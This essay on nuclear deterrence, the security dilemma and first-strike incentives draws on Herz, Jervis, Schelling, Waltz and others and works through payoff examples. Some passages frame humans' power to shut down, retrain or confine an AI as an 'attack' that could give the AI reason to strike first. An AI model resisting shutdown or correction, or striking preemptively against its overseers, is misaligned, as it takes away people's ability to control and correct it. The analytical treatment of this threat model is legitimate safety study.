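# Deterrence and the incentive to strike first, between states and between humans and AI

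## How the power to attack can make a state less safe

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Since 1945 the best-known form has been the threat to answer an attack with nuclear bombs. But a state that can bomb its rival also gives that rival a reason to destroy the bombers before they take off. Scholars of international relations have argued since about 1950 over which of these effects is stronger, and when. The same question now comes up about people and advanced AI systems, because the human power to shut a system down could deter it from attacking or give it a reason to attack first.

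Suppose two states, A and B, each keep a fleet of bombers on open airfields, and each would rather live in peace than win a war. A's bombers should discourage B from attacking, since A could use them to retaliate. But B's planners know that A's bombers could also wreck B's airfields in one morning and leave B unable to retaliate. If B suspects that A is about to attack, its safest course may be to attack first. A's planners can work this out too, so A has reason to fear that B will attack out of fear. The bombers each state bought for safety can therefore give both a reason to strike first, and lead to a war neither wanted.

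### The security dilemma

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, named this problem the security dilemma. In his account, when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each fears attack and so gathers power. This makes its neighbours less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the first group ends up facing the armed neighbours it had feared. Herz considered the atomic standoff of his day the extreme case of a very old problem.

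Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian, reached much the same idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) wrote that people in the heat of a war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find two parties, each half in the right, whom "a terrible predicament" had put at cross-purposes. He argued that in a bad enough situation, ordinary greed and stubbornness are enough to produce a terrible conflict without any great criminal on either side, though he did not think the parties were innocent.

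Herz and Butterfield explained the problem differently. As Booth and Wheeler (2008) read them in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Herz saw fear creating a structure of conflict between groups, a matter of "kill or perish", while Butterfield saw a failure of imagination, in which leaders who know they mean no harm cannot grasp why anyone would doubt it. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming mutual suspicion, but Herz believed two adversaries could come to recognise each other's hostile conduct as a defensive response to their own. Butterfield's pessimism had religious roots. Hall (2002), in *History, Christianity and diplomacy*, traces the central themes of his writing in these years to his Methodism and the doctrine of original sin. If Herz was right, explanation and reassurance can reduce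 the danger, though on Butterfield's view they mostly cannot.

Most later writers start from the political scientist Robert Jervis's definition of the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) wrote that when a state takes steps to protect itself, it often makes other states less safe. Both sides may end up worse off as a result. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can bar the windows without making the neighbours less safe. His example from international politics is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. The Germans knew that in any quarrel Britain could threaten their colonies and trade.

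States can sometimes escape this danger by buying only defensive weapons, but defensive weapons are hard to distinguish from offensive ones. Booth and Wheeler point out that a shield helps its owner attack if the owner also carries a sword. The administration of George W. Bush presented missile defence as protection against limited attacks from countries such as Iran and North Korea. Critics replied that the United States could one day use the system alongside its own nuclear missiles in a disarming strike.

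### Attacking first, and why

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes two kinds of attack that politicians often confuse. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A state launches a preventive attack because it expects the other side to be stronger later, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. The puzzle of the two bomber fleets concerns preemption.

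According to RAND, a state's temptation to attack early depends on how certain it is that its adversary will otherwise strike, and on the first-strike advantage, meaning how much better a side does in a war if it attacks first than if it is attacked first. The calculation includes political as well as military effects. In October 1973 Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt because it expected the political damage to outweigh a considerable military advantage.

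A state has a second-strike capability if its forces can survive an attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when war seems likely.

### Greed and fear as separate causes of war

Two simple games show why it matters what a state wants as well as what it can do. In both, each side chooses between striking and waiting without knowing the other's choice. The table shows how A ranks the four possible outcomes, and B's ranking is the same with the roles swapped.

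| What happens | A's ranking in the prisoner's dilemma | A's ranking in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side strikes | 2nd | 1st |
| A strikes while B waits | 1st | 2nd |
| Both strike | 3rd | 3rd |
| B strikes while A waits | 4th | 4th |

Only the top two rows differ, but that changes the incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by striking whether B waits or strikes, and the same holds for B. Both therefore attack and get their third choice, although both would have got their second by waiting. Fear is not necessary for this result, since A would attack for gain even if it knew B was harmless.

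The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the rest get nothing. Every hunter likes stag best, so a hunter deserts only if he expects someone else to desert. Jervis lists reasons a hunter might expect this: another hunter may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a rabbit, or may himself doubt a third. Voicing such a suspicion makes desertion more likely. Two states that rank the outcomes this way would go to war only out of fear.

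Glaser (2024) argues in *Fear Factor* that a greedy state calls for deterrence, while an insecure one confronts its rivals with the security dilemma, which is harder to resolve because more arms may feed the insecurity. A government cannot be sure which kind of state it faces. British leaders in the 1930s took Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. They treated an aggressor as a frightened defender of the status quo, which Jervis counts as the opposite of the error he mostly warns against.

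Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is easier to sustain when the game is repeated, because a state that expects to face its rival again has future cooperation to lose. The prospect of losing it is a weaker restraint on a first strike, because a strike that disarms the victim may leave no later rounds.

### A worked example

Suppose A has the preferences of the assurance game, with illustrative payoffs. Peace is worth 4 to A, striking while B waits is worth 3, a war that both sides start is worth 1, and waiting while B strikes is worth s. A does not know what B will do, but believes that B will strike with probability p.

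If A waits, it gets 4 with probability 1 − p and s with probability p. If A strikes, it gets 3 with probability 1 − p and 1 with probability p. On average, then:

- waiting is worth 4(1 − p) + sp
- striking is worth 3(1 − p) + p, which comes to 3 − 2p

Striking is better when 3 − 2p is greater than 4 − 4p + sp. Collecting the terms in p gives p(2 − s) > 1, and so, for any s below 2, A should strike when

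p > 1/(2 − s)

If B meant no harm, striking gives A 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. If B was going to attack anyway, striking gives A 1 instead of s, a gain of 1 − s. The worse A fares when it holds back and is attacked (a lower s), the less suspicion it needs to justify striking.

When s = 0, the threshold is 1/2, so A attacks only if it thinks B is more likely than not to attack. If B then acquires bombers that could disarm A on the ground, s drops to −3 and the threshold falls to 1/5. In a crisis where A puts the chance of an attack at one in three, A would have waited before B bought the bombers, but now it strikes. B's purchase has provoked the attack B feared, even though A is no greedier than before and B may have bought the bombers purely for protection.

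If A instead protects its own forces so well that a surprise attack achieves little, s rises to 1 and so does the threshold. No probability exceeds 1, so A never does better by striking. A would still rather start a war than suffer the first blow of one (3 against 1), so it still has a first-strike advantage in the literal sense. But that advantage no longer gives A a reason to strike, because A loses by striking a peaceful rival and gains nothing by striking a hostile one.

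B's bombers frighten A, but they can also deter it if enough of them would survive A's strike to bomb A in return. The prospect of retaliation lowers the payoff of 3 that A expects from striking a waiting rival. If s stays at −3 and that payoff falls to 2, the threshold rises from 1/5 to 1/3. If the payoff falls to 0, the threshold returns to 1/2, where it was before B bought the bombers. The bombers therefore make B safer than it was without them only if A expects retaliation to lower that payoff by more than 3. Bombers parked in the open, which A could destroy in a morning, lower s without lowering A's payoff from striking, so on these numbers they make B less safe.

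Retaliation serves a different purpose if A is greedy. The values are then swapped, so that peace is worth 3 to A and striking a waiting rival is worth 4. A attacks however peaceful it thinks B is. If B has a retaliatory force that lowers the value of that strike by 2, peace becomes A's first choice. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which A would go to war only out of fear. Deterrence then works as its advocates claim, though the same bombers may still cause that fear.

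### What moves the threshold

Jervis argues that cooperation also becomes more likely as its rewards grow, as the gains from exploiting the other side shrink, and as mutual conflict becomes more harmful. The example fits his argument. With s = 0, raising the value of peace from 4 to 5 lifts the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does cutting the value of a surprise attack from 3 to 2. Still, he thinks the security dilemma depends most on how much a state is harmed by being exploited, which s represents here. A state that can withstand an attack can wait to see what its rival does instead of having to guess. Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, an island with stable politics, could watch disturbances on the Continent from a distance. Austria, with strong powers on every side, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs because it would be too late to respond once an aggressor had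 shown itself.

A state may therefore want its enemy to be harder to hurt. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union built missiles hardened against attack. If those missiles could survive an American strike, Soviet leaders would have less reason to fire on a false alarm. Jervis concedes that the United States would lose some of its power to coerce, and that a protected rival might feel free to cause trouble elsewhere.

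A state can also change p by persuading its rival that it will not attack. When Khrushchev signalled during the Cuban missile crisis that he was willing to withdraw his missiles, he also told Kennedy that the Soviets understood they could not attack the United States successfully, so an American preemptive strike would have had no purpose. Unlike the payoffs, p depends on what B thinks A will do, and the economist Thomas Schelling modelled how each side's fear of attack can reinforce the other's.

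Scholars still dispute how much these conditions vary in practice. Jervis argues that they vary a great deal, and that states can largely escape the dilemma where defence is easier than attack. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, counters that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. Both could be partly right, since Rosato's claim concerns competition rather than the threshold for attack. Two states might arm against each other for decades while s stays high enough that neither ever wants to strike first.

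### What the example leaves open

The arithmetic assumes that leaders consider how much their rival fears them, but some historical evidence suggests they do not. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether any nation not planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed that none did, and added the Biblical line that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". He was defending the treaty before the Senate, so he may have been less certain in private. But a leader who believed this would not notice that his own arms were lowering the other side's threshold for striking first, and would read Soviet countermeasures as proof of bad intent. Jervis adds that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ greatly from how vulnerable they are.

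It is also unclear whether this example applies to an AI system that humans can shut down. The human attack would be to switch the system off, retrain it, or confine it so that it cannot pursue its goals, and s would be the value of that outcome to the system. The example gives no reason to think that an AI would rank peace with humans first, as A does with B. It also leaves open whether an AI would assign a value to its own shutdown at all, and what could serve the same function as the protected forces that made striking pointless for A.

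## The case that fear of a first strike feeds on itself

In the worked example, p, the probability that A assigns to an attack by B, was fixed. But if each side's fear raises the other's, p can rise during a crisis, and a small suspicion could grow until both sides attack, even though both prefer peace. On this view, weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first are dangerous regardless of what their owners intend.

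### When fear does not compound

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of a first strike could feed on itself between two people who reason correctly. His example is a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder means to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot. Schelling asked whether these layers of suspicion work as a "multiplier", turning a temptation too weak to cause an attack into one strong enough. He reprinted the paper as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he points out that business partners who might run off with the joint funds have the same problem.

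The mathematician John von Neumann thought the United States had a reason to attack that did not depend on this spiral. According to Field (2014), *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, he saw the standoff with the Soviet Union as a prisoner's dilemma and concluded that the United States should attack at once. Schelling instead gave the players in his model the preferences of an assurance game.

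Schelling first tried listing each suspicion separately: the chance that the other man wants to shoot, the chance that he thinks I want to, the chance that he thinks I think he wants to, and so on. He gave this up because nothing connected the numbers, so a player would have to guess each one independently. Instead, he gave each side a single basic chance of attacking when it should not, whether through madness, accident or a hidden preference for war, and assumed that both sides knew both probabilities.

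In his illustration, peace is worth 1 to each side, surprising a rival who waits is worth 0.5, a war that both start is worth 0, and being surprised is worth −0.5. By the arithmetic of the previous section, a side should strike once it thinks an attack more likely than not. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, the danger does not grow through A fearing B's 20% and B fearing A's fear. Allowing for these irrational attacks, holding back is worth 0.64 to each side if both make it their policy, while attacking a rival with that policy is worth 0.4. Neither side's 20% is enough to make the other strike, and because both can see this, neither has reason to fear more than the other's 20%.

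With an 80% chance on each side, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.10, so both attack. Both also attack when only one side is dangerous. If B's figure is 80% and A's is 20%, A strikes in self-defence, and B, foreseeing this, strikes too. The chance of attack therefore either stays at its basic level or jumps to certainty. Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn. He was looking for a gradual build-up but found a tipping point.

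Schelling also concluded that when a state's ability to surprise its rival makes war likely, the state can gain by visibly giving up some of that ability or by paying for the rival's alarm system. He compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

### Bombers on alert

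Fear does build up by degrees if people shoot from nervousness. Suppose the householder and the burglar each become more likely to fire as they grow more frightened. Each then sees that the other is nervous and becomes more nervous himself. Schelling found the same effect in a committee that votes on whether to attack, if its members differ in how much danger they will tolerate and chance decides who attends.

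Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, had spent several years studying how the bombers of the Strategic Air Command could survive a Soviet attack on their bases. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued against the common belief that owning nuclear weapons was enough to deter an attack. To retaliate, a force must survive the attack, receive its orders, reach the enemy with enough fuel, and get through the air defences. An Air & Space Forces Magazine article, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, drew the lesson that a country should count only the forces it would have left after the first strike. By that measure, a large fleet on a few unprotected airfields might deter very little, and destroying it would be the most valuable thing a Soviet surprise attack could achieve.

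Wohlstetter recommended shelters and dispersal, but above all speed. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of Schelling's idea, describes a RAND report of September 1956 in which Wohlstetter's group proposed getting the bombers into the air within minutes of an alarm. The bombers would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a further order. By October 1957, Wilson writes, the Air Force was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert.

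This made the bombers harder to destroy, but it also meant they would take off on false alarms. Wohlstetter accepted this, because a force that ignored doubtful warnings might ignore a real one. When the National Security Council heard about the procedure in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own weapons. That month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told reporters to imagine Soviet bombers taking off in reply to a false American alarm. In his scenario, the two fleets would meet over the Arctic, and each side would conclude that the other had attacked. He had read a press report that American bombers had taken off several times after radar operators picked up meteorites and birds.

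In Schelling's model, a warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A side that grows more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more reason to fear an attack, so it also acts on weaker evidence.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half a percentage point for every point the other's rises. A fault that adds one point to A's chance then adds half a point to B's, which adds a quarter of a point to A's, and so on. The increases shrink until A's chance levels off about 1.3 points higher than it began, and B's about 0.7 points higher. If each side reacts by nine-tenths of a point instead, A's chance ends up more than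 five points higher. If each side reacts by a full point, both chances keep rising.

A may instead respond to B's more sensitive warning system by waiting for better evidence before launching. If that system would also detect A's bombers on their way, a mistaken launch would do A more harm. But where each side's precautions make the other quicker to launch, both would gain from less sensitive systems. Schelling even found cases in which both would do best with no warning system at all. An agreement to make systems less sensitive would be hard to verify, because inspectors can't observe how long a commander will wait to be sure.

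Wilson traces this model to Schelling's training in Keynesian economics, where a change in spending spreads through national income in much the same way. In the model's simplest version, each side reacts to the other's current settings without trying to predict the other's next move. Schelling showed that sides that do reason about each other's choices can reach the same outcome. The model produces a gradual build-up only because its warning system makes mistakes, so it does not show that two rational governments with perfect radar would frighten each other into war.

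### A cascade of thresholds

In Schelling's version with known odds, each side could work out exactly what it would take to make the other strike. Fear can compound between rational players when they lack that knowledge. A government could not learn how nervous its rival is from even perfect radar.

Suppose two rival states are drawn at random from a large population. One state in ten would attack regardless of what it believed about its rival. Each of the others attacks if it thinks the probability that its rival will attack is above its own threshold. Every state knows its own threshold and how common each threshold is in the population, but not its rival's threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 in a nervous population, and from 0.2 to 1 in a calmer one.

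Every state faces at least a 0.10 chance of attack, because a tenth of states always attack. In the nervous population, this is enough to make the states with thresholds below 0.10 attack too. They make up one-eighth of the remaining 90%, or about 11% of the total, so the chance of attack rises to 0.21. The states with thresholds between 0.10 and 0.21 then attack, and so on.

| Step of reasoning | Chance of attack, thresholds 0 to 0.8 | Chance of attack, thresholds 0.2 to 1 |
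|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.10 |

These numbers climb through reasoning alone, before any state attacks. Each government can work through the steps on its own, and in the nervous population this reasoning leads every state to attack, including states that would have waited at any risk below 79%.

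In the calmer population no state has a threshold below 0.2, so the initial 0.10 chance of attack leads no state to attack out of fear. Even a scare that raised the estimated chance to 0.5 would fade, because only 44% of states would attack at that level. Once states worked this out, their estimate would drop to 0.44, then 0.37, and eventually back to 0.10.

The number of incurable aggressors matters less than how nervousness is distributed among the other states. In the nervous population, one aggressor in a thousand would be enough to set off the whole cascade, while in the calmer population it takes more than one in five. The cascade continues only if there are slightly less nervous states for it to spread to at every stage, so a gap near the most nervous end stops it.

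### A proof, and what talk can do

Baliga and Sjöström proved a result of this kind in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each has a payoff of 0. A government that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d. Arming lowers a government's payoff by c, and a government that arms alone gains a small advantage μ. Each government knows its own c, which may reflect money, politics or conscience, but knows only how likely each possible value of its rival's c is. A government with c below μ always arms. Any other government would prefer that neither side arm.

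Let F(c) be the share of governments whose cost is c or less. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" is that, for every possible cost c,

F(c) × d ≥ c

Suppose a government whose cost of arming is c expects every government with a lower cost to arm. Its expected loss from staying unarmed is F(c) × d. If that loss is at least c for every value of c, fear spreads from governments with low costs to those with higher costs until all of them arm. This is the only equilibrium, however small μ is and however rare the governments that want weapons for their own sake.

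With d = 10 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 8, a government with a cost of 4 expects half of its possible rivals to have lower costs. If they arm, it would lose 5 on average by staying unarmed, so it arms too. When μ is tiny, a government arms once it puts the chance of its rival arming above roughly c/d, so these costs give thresholds from 0 to 0.8, as in the nervous population. If no government had a cost below 2, the condition would fail, and a peaceful equilibrium could survive.

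The governments in this model understand the spiral perfectly and arm anyway, whereas Jervis had argued that spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. But the governments must be seriously unsure of each other. The condition fails if each is nearly certain of the other's cost of arming, and the contagion cannot start if either government's cost is public knowledge. In an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, states were either greedy or peaceful, and a few greedy states gave the peaceful ones no reason to arm because there were no states in between to spread the fear.

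Talking might seem useless here, since every government wants its rival unarmed and so has reason to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that it can still work. Before choosing, each government sends a dovish or a hawkish message that costs nothing and commits it to nothing. If the tougher governments all sent hawkish messages and the milder ones dovish messages, everyone would still arm. The equilibrium that helps has a stranger pattern, in which the very toughest governments talk like the mildest:

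- Governments with the lowest costs, including those that always arm, send dovish messages and then arm, hoping to catch a rival unarmed.
- Governments with somewhat higher costs send hawkish messages. They hold back if the rival also sounds hawkish and arm if it sounds dovish.
- Governments with the highest costs, by far the largest group when μ is small, send dovish messages. They hold back if the rival also sounds dovish and arm if it sounds hawkish.

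The middle group sends hawkish messages because it cares most about knowing what the rival will do. By identifying itself, it breaks the chain of fear. A mild government that hears a dovish message now knows that its rival is either mild too or one of the rare aggressors, and the risk is low enough to accept. As μ shrinks, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty almost to zero. But aggressors sometimes fool mild governments, and no equilibrium with useful talk can prevent this. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a false dove is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. They suggest that the Americans and Soviets may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963.

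Talk is a limited remedy. Governments may ignore what the other says, and then the arms race goes ahead. Talk also cannot fix a faulty warning system. Baliga and Sjöström say their results on talk do not apply to the decision to start a war if leaders see a large advantage in moving first, because a government may then want to strike even a rival it believes to be peaceful. The fear of a disarming first strike is strongest in those cases.

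### Jervis's four worlds

The size of that advantage depends partly on weapons and geography. Jervis reduces the matter to two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land or to hold one's own. The second is whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

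| | States cannot tell attack from defence | States can tell attack from defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous world. A state can protect itself only by threatening others, and cannot prove that it means no harm. | A peaceful state can show its intentions by what it builds, but aggression pays, so others must stay on guard. |
| **Defence has the advantage** | Arms still alarm the neighbours, but each side can restore its safety at a modest cost. | The safest world. A state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and an aggressor gives itself away. |

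The two variables affect different parts of the cascade. An advantage for attack makes it worse to be hit first, which lowers the thresholds. Weapons that could serve for either attack or defense leave each side unsure whether its rival is greedy or merely afraid, a doubt the cascade depends on. The American bombers of the 1950s met both conditions for the most dangerous world, because they were easy to destroy on the ground and the aircraft that would retaliate could also have carried out a surprise attack.

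Jervis separates two meanings of an advantage for attack. Offsetting a dollar of offence may cost more than a dollar of defence, which mainly drives arms races. Or a state may do better, with the forces it already has, by striking first than by being struck, which matters most in a crisis. Even Bismarck, who once called preventive war suicide from fear of death, said that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

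Jervis argues that when attack has the advantage, peaceful states also find it harder to cooperate. Leaders expect wars to be short and profitable. They cannot wait for clear evidence that a rival is arming, because the war might end before their own factories could produce weapons in response. They also recruit allies in peacetime, which tends to divide states into two tense camps. When wars are frequent, leaders learn to read ambiguous behaviour as hostile.

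Leaders respond to the advantage they believe an attacker has, even though it may not exist. Bismarck's quick victories persuaded European governments that the next war would also be short and decisive, so they signed lasting alliances and reacted sharply to each other's military budgets. When the war came in 1914, defence proved so strong that Britain and France struggled for years to push the Germans out of France.

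Jervis thinks that fear of a first strike does not always feed on itself. The strategist Herman Kahn had warned against ultimatums because they were likely to provoke a preemptive strike, but Jervis replied that Kahn wrongly assumed it always helps to strike first. Where defence has the advantage, a state that expects an attack does better to prepare its defences and wait, and its preparations give its rival no new reason to strike.

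## The case that the power to retaliate prevents attack

Jervis thought fear was only one route to war. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts two explanations. In the spiral model, each side's precautions frighten the other until one attacks. In the deterrence model, wars start because an aggressor comes to believe that its opponents are too weak or too timid to stop it. An aggressor that wins one concession expects to win the next, so a state may have to stand firm over something that hardly matters in itself. The standard example is the 1930s, when Britain and France let Hitler send troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and helped give him part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. In 1939 he invaded Poland, apparently expecting them to back down again.

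The policy that makes sense under one model is a mistake under the other. Jervis concluded that neither model is right in general, and that a government has to judge what its rival wants. Nuclear deterrence appeals partly because it seems to make this judgement less important. A state that expects to lose its own cities if it attacks has a reason to hold back, whether it is greedy or afraid.

### Waltz on the cost of nuclear war

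The American theorist Kenneth Waltz took this argument further than most. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that the world might become safer if more countries acquired the bomb, as long as they did so slowly.

Waltz first explains why governments risk war. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War with little information because they expected an easy victory. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States in the hope that a series of possible but unlikely events would lead to a compromise peace. Countries with conventional weapons can take such gambles because they know that even defeat will do limited damage. In a nuclear war, they couldn't be sure of surviving. Leaders don't need a close estimate of the balance of forces to see this, since it hardly matters whether they would lose two cities or ten. Waltz asks why Kennedy or Khrushchev would have gone to war over Cuba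 in 1962, when neither had much to gain and both could have lost everything.

Nuclear weapons should also make a state less likely to attack out of fear alone. Before 1914, Germany planned to defeat France quickly because it feared a long war on two fronts. A country that can punish any invader has less need to strike early, or to conquer land so that its army has room to retreat.

Waltz accepts that exposed forces tempt both sides to strike first, but he thinks nuclear forces rarely stay exposed. A deterrent force, he says, must meet three requirements:

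- Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back.
- Its survival must not depend on firing early, in response to what may be a false alarm.
- Nobody must be able to fire it by accident or without authority.

He thought even a poor country could manage this, because nuclear warheads are small and easy to move. A state with ten real weapons and ten dummies could leave an attacker unsure of destroying all the real ones. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised it could destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee the rest.

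The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts the third requirement most. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his published debate with Waltz, he argues that new nuclear states lack the organisations to control their weapons safely. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair to Waltz, who has to be right every time, while Sagan has to be right only once. No nuclear power has attacked another with nuclear weapons, which supports Waltz, but this record doesn't show how close any of them came or whether the threat of retaliation stopped them. Stein (1995) describes how hard it is to judge whether nuclear threats worked, partly because American leaders' memories often differ from the historical evidence.

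Nuclear deterrence may also leave room for smaller wars, because two sides that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight a conventional one. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought at Kargil in 1999. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) cites a dispute among scholars over whether the tests prompted the fighting or whether it happened in spite of them. Waltz answered the general worry about smaller wars by arguing that nuclear states have little reason to fight, because they can risk fighting only for small gains.

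### Why survival counts for more than numbers

The number of missiles that survive an attack depends on how many there were, how many warheads the attacker fires at each, and how likely each warhead is to destroy its target. Suppose a state has 200 missiles in known positions, and each attacking warhead has a 50% chance of destroying its target. On average, 100 missiles survive if the attacker fires one warhead at each, 50 survive if it fires two, and 25 survive if it fires three. Each extra round destroys only half of the missiles that remain, so the last few take the most warheads to destroy.

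In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling used the same odds to show how an arms limit could backfire. He assumed a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack and worked out how many missiles the attacker would have to fire to leave fewer than that.

| Missiles the defender starts with | Missiles the attacker must fire | Attacking missiles for each defending one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 | 1 |
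| 400 | more than 800 | 2 |
| 800 | more than 2,400 | 3 |

Fewer missiles can be less stable, although larger arsenals would do more damage if deterrence failed. Suppose a treaty cuts both sides from 800 single-warhead missiles to 200, and each missile has a 50% chance of destroying an enemy missile. A side that fired everything would have left its victim with 400 missiles under the old ceiling, but would leave 100 under the new one, which is only just enough to deter an attack. If the attacker had secretly kept 200 extra missiles, the victim would be left with 50, compared with about 350 under the old ceiling. Better accuracy has a similar effect. If each missile had an 80% chance of success, a full attack without cheating would leave 40 missiles out of 200, compared with 160 out of 800.

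Putting several warheads on each missile makes the problem worse. Suppose both sides have 200 exposed missiles with three warheads each. An attacker could fire half its missiles, sending 300 warheads at the other side's 200 missiles and destroying 125 of them. The attacker would then have 100 missiles against 75. Each side can see beforehand that it would be behind if it waited and the other struck.

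An attacker has to find submarines before it can fire at them, and extra warheads don't help it find them. A country with missile submarines can therefore wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that its missiles will still be there the next day, and its rival has less reason to fear a hasty launch. The bombers on fifteen-minute alert did not give either side this reassurance.

How much submarines stabilize deterrence depends partly on where they patrol. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a submarine firing on a low trajectory could hit a target 2,000 km away in about ten minutes. A submarine close to a rival's coast could strike bombers and command posts before they had time to react.

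### Why a threat needs assurance

Even a force that is certain to survive an attack can fail to deter one. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pointed out that the threat "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes he won't be shot if he stops. Deterrence therefore also requires assurance, the promise that a rival who does not attack will not be attacked.

Suppose that being left in peace is worth 0 to A, attacking B and suffering retaliation is worth −80, and being attacked first is worth −100. If A thinks B will attack with probability q, waiting is worth −100q. A therefore does better by attacking once q is above 0.8, even though B's retaliation would be catastrophic. If B could retaliate harder, so that attacking was worth −90 to A, the threshold would rise to 0.9. But A would still attack if it were certain that B was going to, so B also has to persuade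 A that it will be safe if it holds back.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon writes that North Korea's Kim Jong Un might plausibly launch missiles if he believed he was losing power. The threat to destroy his country in return would deter him less if he expected to fall anyway. An enemy that wants to deter him therefore has a reason not to threaten his rule.

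A reply to Waltz, *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World*, argues that lasting order requires nuclear powers to build trust, because fear of destruction cannot sustain it permanently. Assurance requires less than trust. A needs to believe only that B will not attack if A does not, and it may believe this because it knows B fears destruction too.

### When backing down is possible

The last example gave A only two choices, to attack or to wait. In the games Powell (1989) studied in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, a government can also end a crisis by giving way. This option makes a large difference, and a crisis can stay completely stable even when striking first has an advantage.

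Suppose A loses 20 by giving way and 80 by attacking first. Attacking first is still better than being attacked, but A would never choose it, however likely war seemed if the crisis continued, because A loses less by giving way. Khrushchev gave way in 1962 when he withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy's pledge not to invade the island made it easier for him.

The result depends on B accepting A's surrender. If B attacks anyway with probability r, giving way is worth −20 − 80r to A, and attacking is better once r exceeds 0.75. A leader who expects to be executed after surrendering might also rate surrender far below −20. A government can back down only while it controls events, so if a faulty radar or a frightened commander could start the war, some danger remains until the forces stand down. Powell identifies four conditions that together ensure stability. His result shows that a first-strike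 advantage is not enough by itself to make a nuclear crisis unstable. This is a narrower claim than Waltz's, which is that nuclear weapons make war unlikely.

### What it costs to keep the peace

Successful deterrence can also be expensive. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model two identical states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They find that the states' welfare first falls and then rises as attack gains the advantage over defence.

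When defence is much stronger than attack, small armies are enough to keep the peace, and both states do best. As attacking gets easier, each must spend more to deter the other. States do worst when neither attack nor defence has much of an advantage. Extra arms then make the most difference, so states buy a great many, and their wars are long and destructive. When attack is much stronger, war is likely but quick, and the winner, with no rival left, no longer needs an army. Welfare is somewhat higher than when the two are closely matched, but never as high as when defence is much stronger.

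The simplest version of the model shows how the cost of arms can undermine peace. Each state has resources of 1 a year and spends a share *a* of them on arms. The two states divide some disputed issues, worth γ a year in total, equally in peacetime. They value next year at a fraction δ of this year. If *p* is the attacker's chance of winning and *w* is the yearly benefit of winning, the payoffs imply that attacking a peaceful rival is worthwhile when

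p × w > γ/2 + δ(1 − a)

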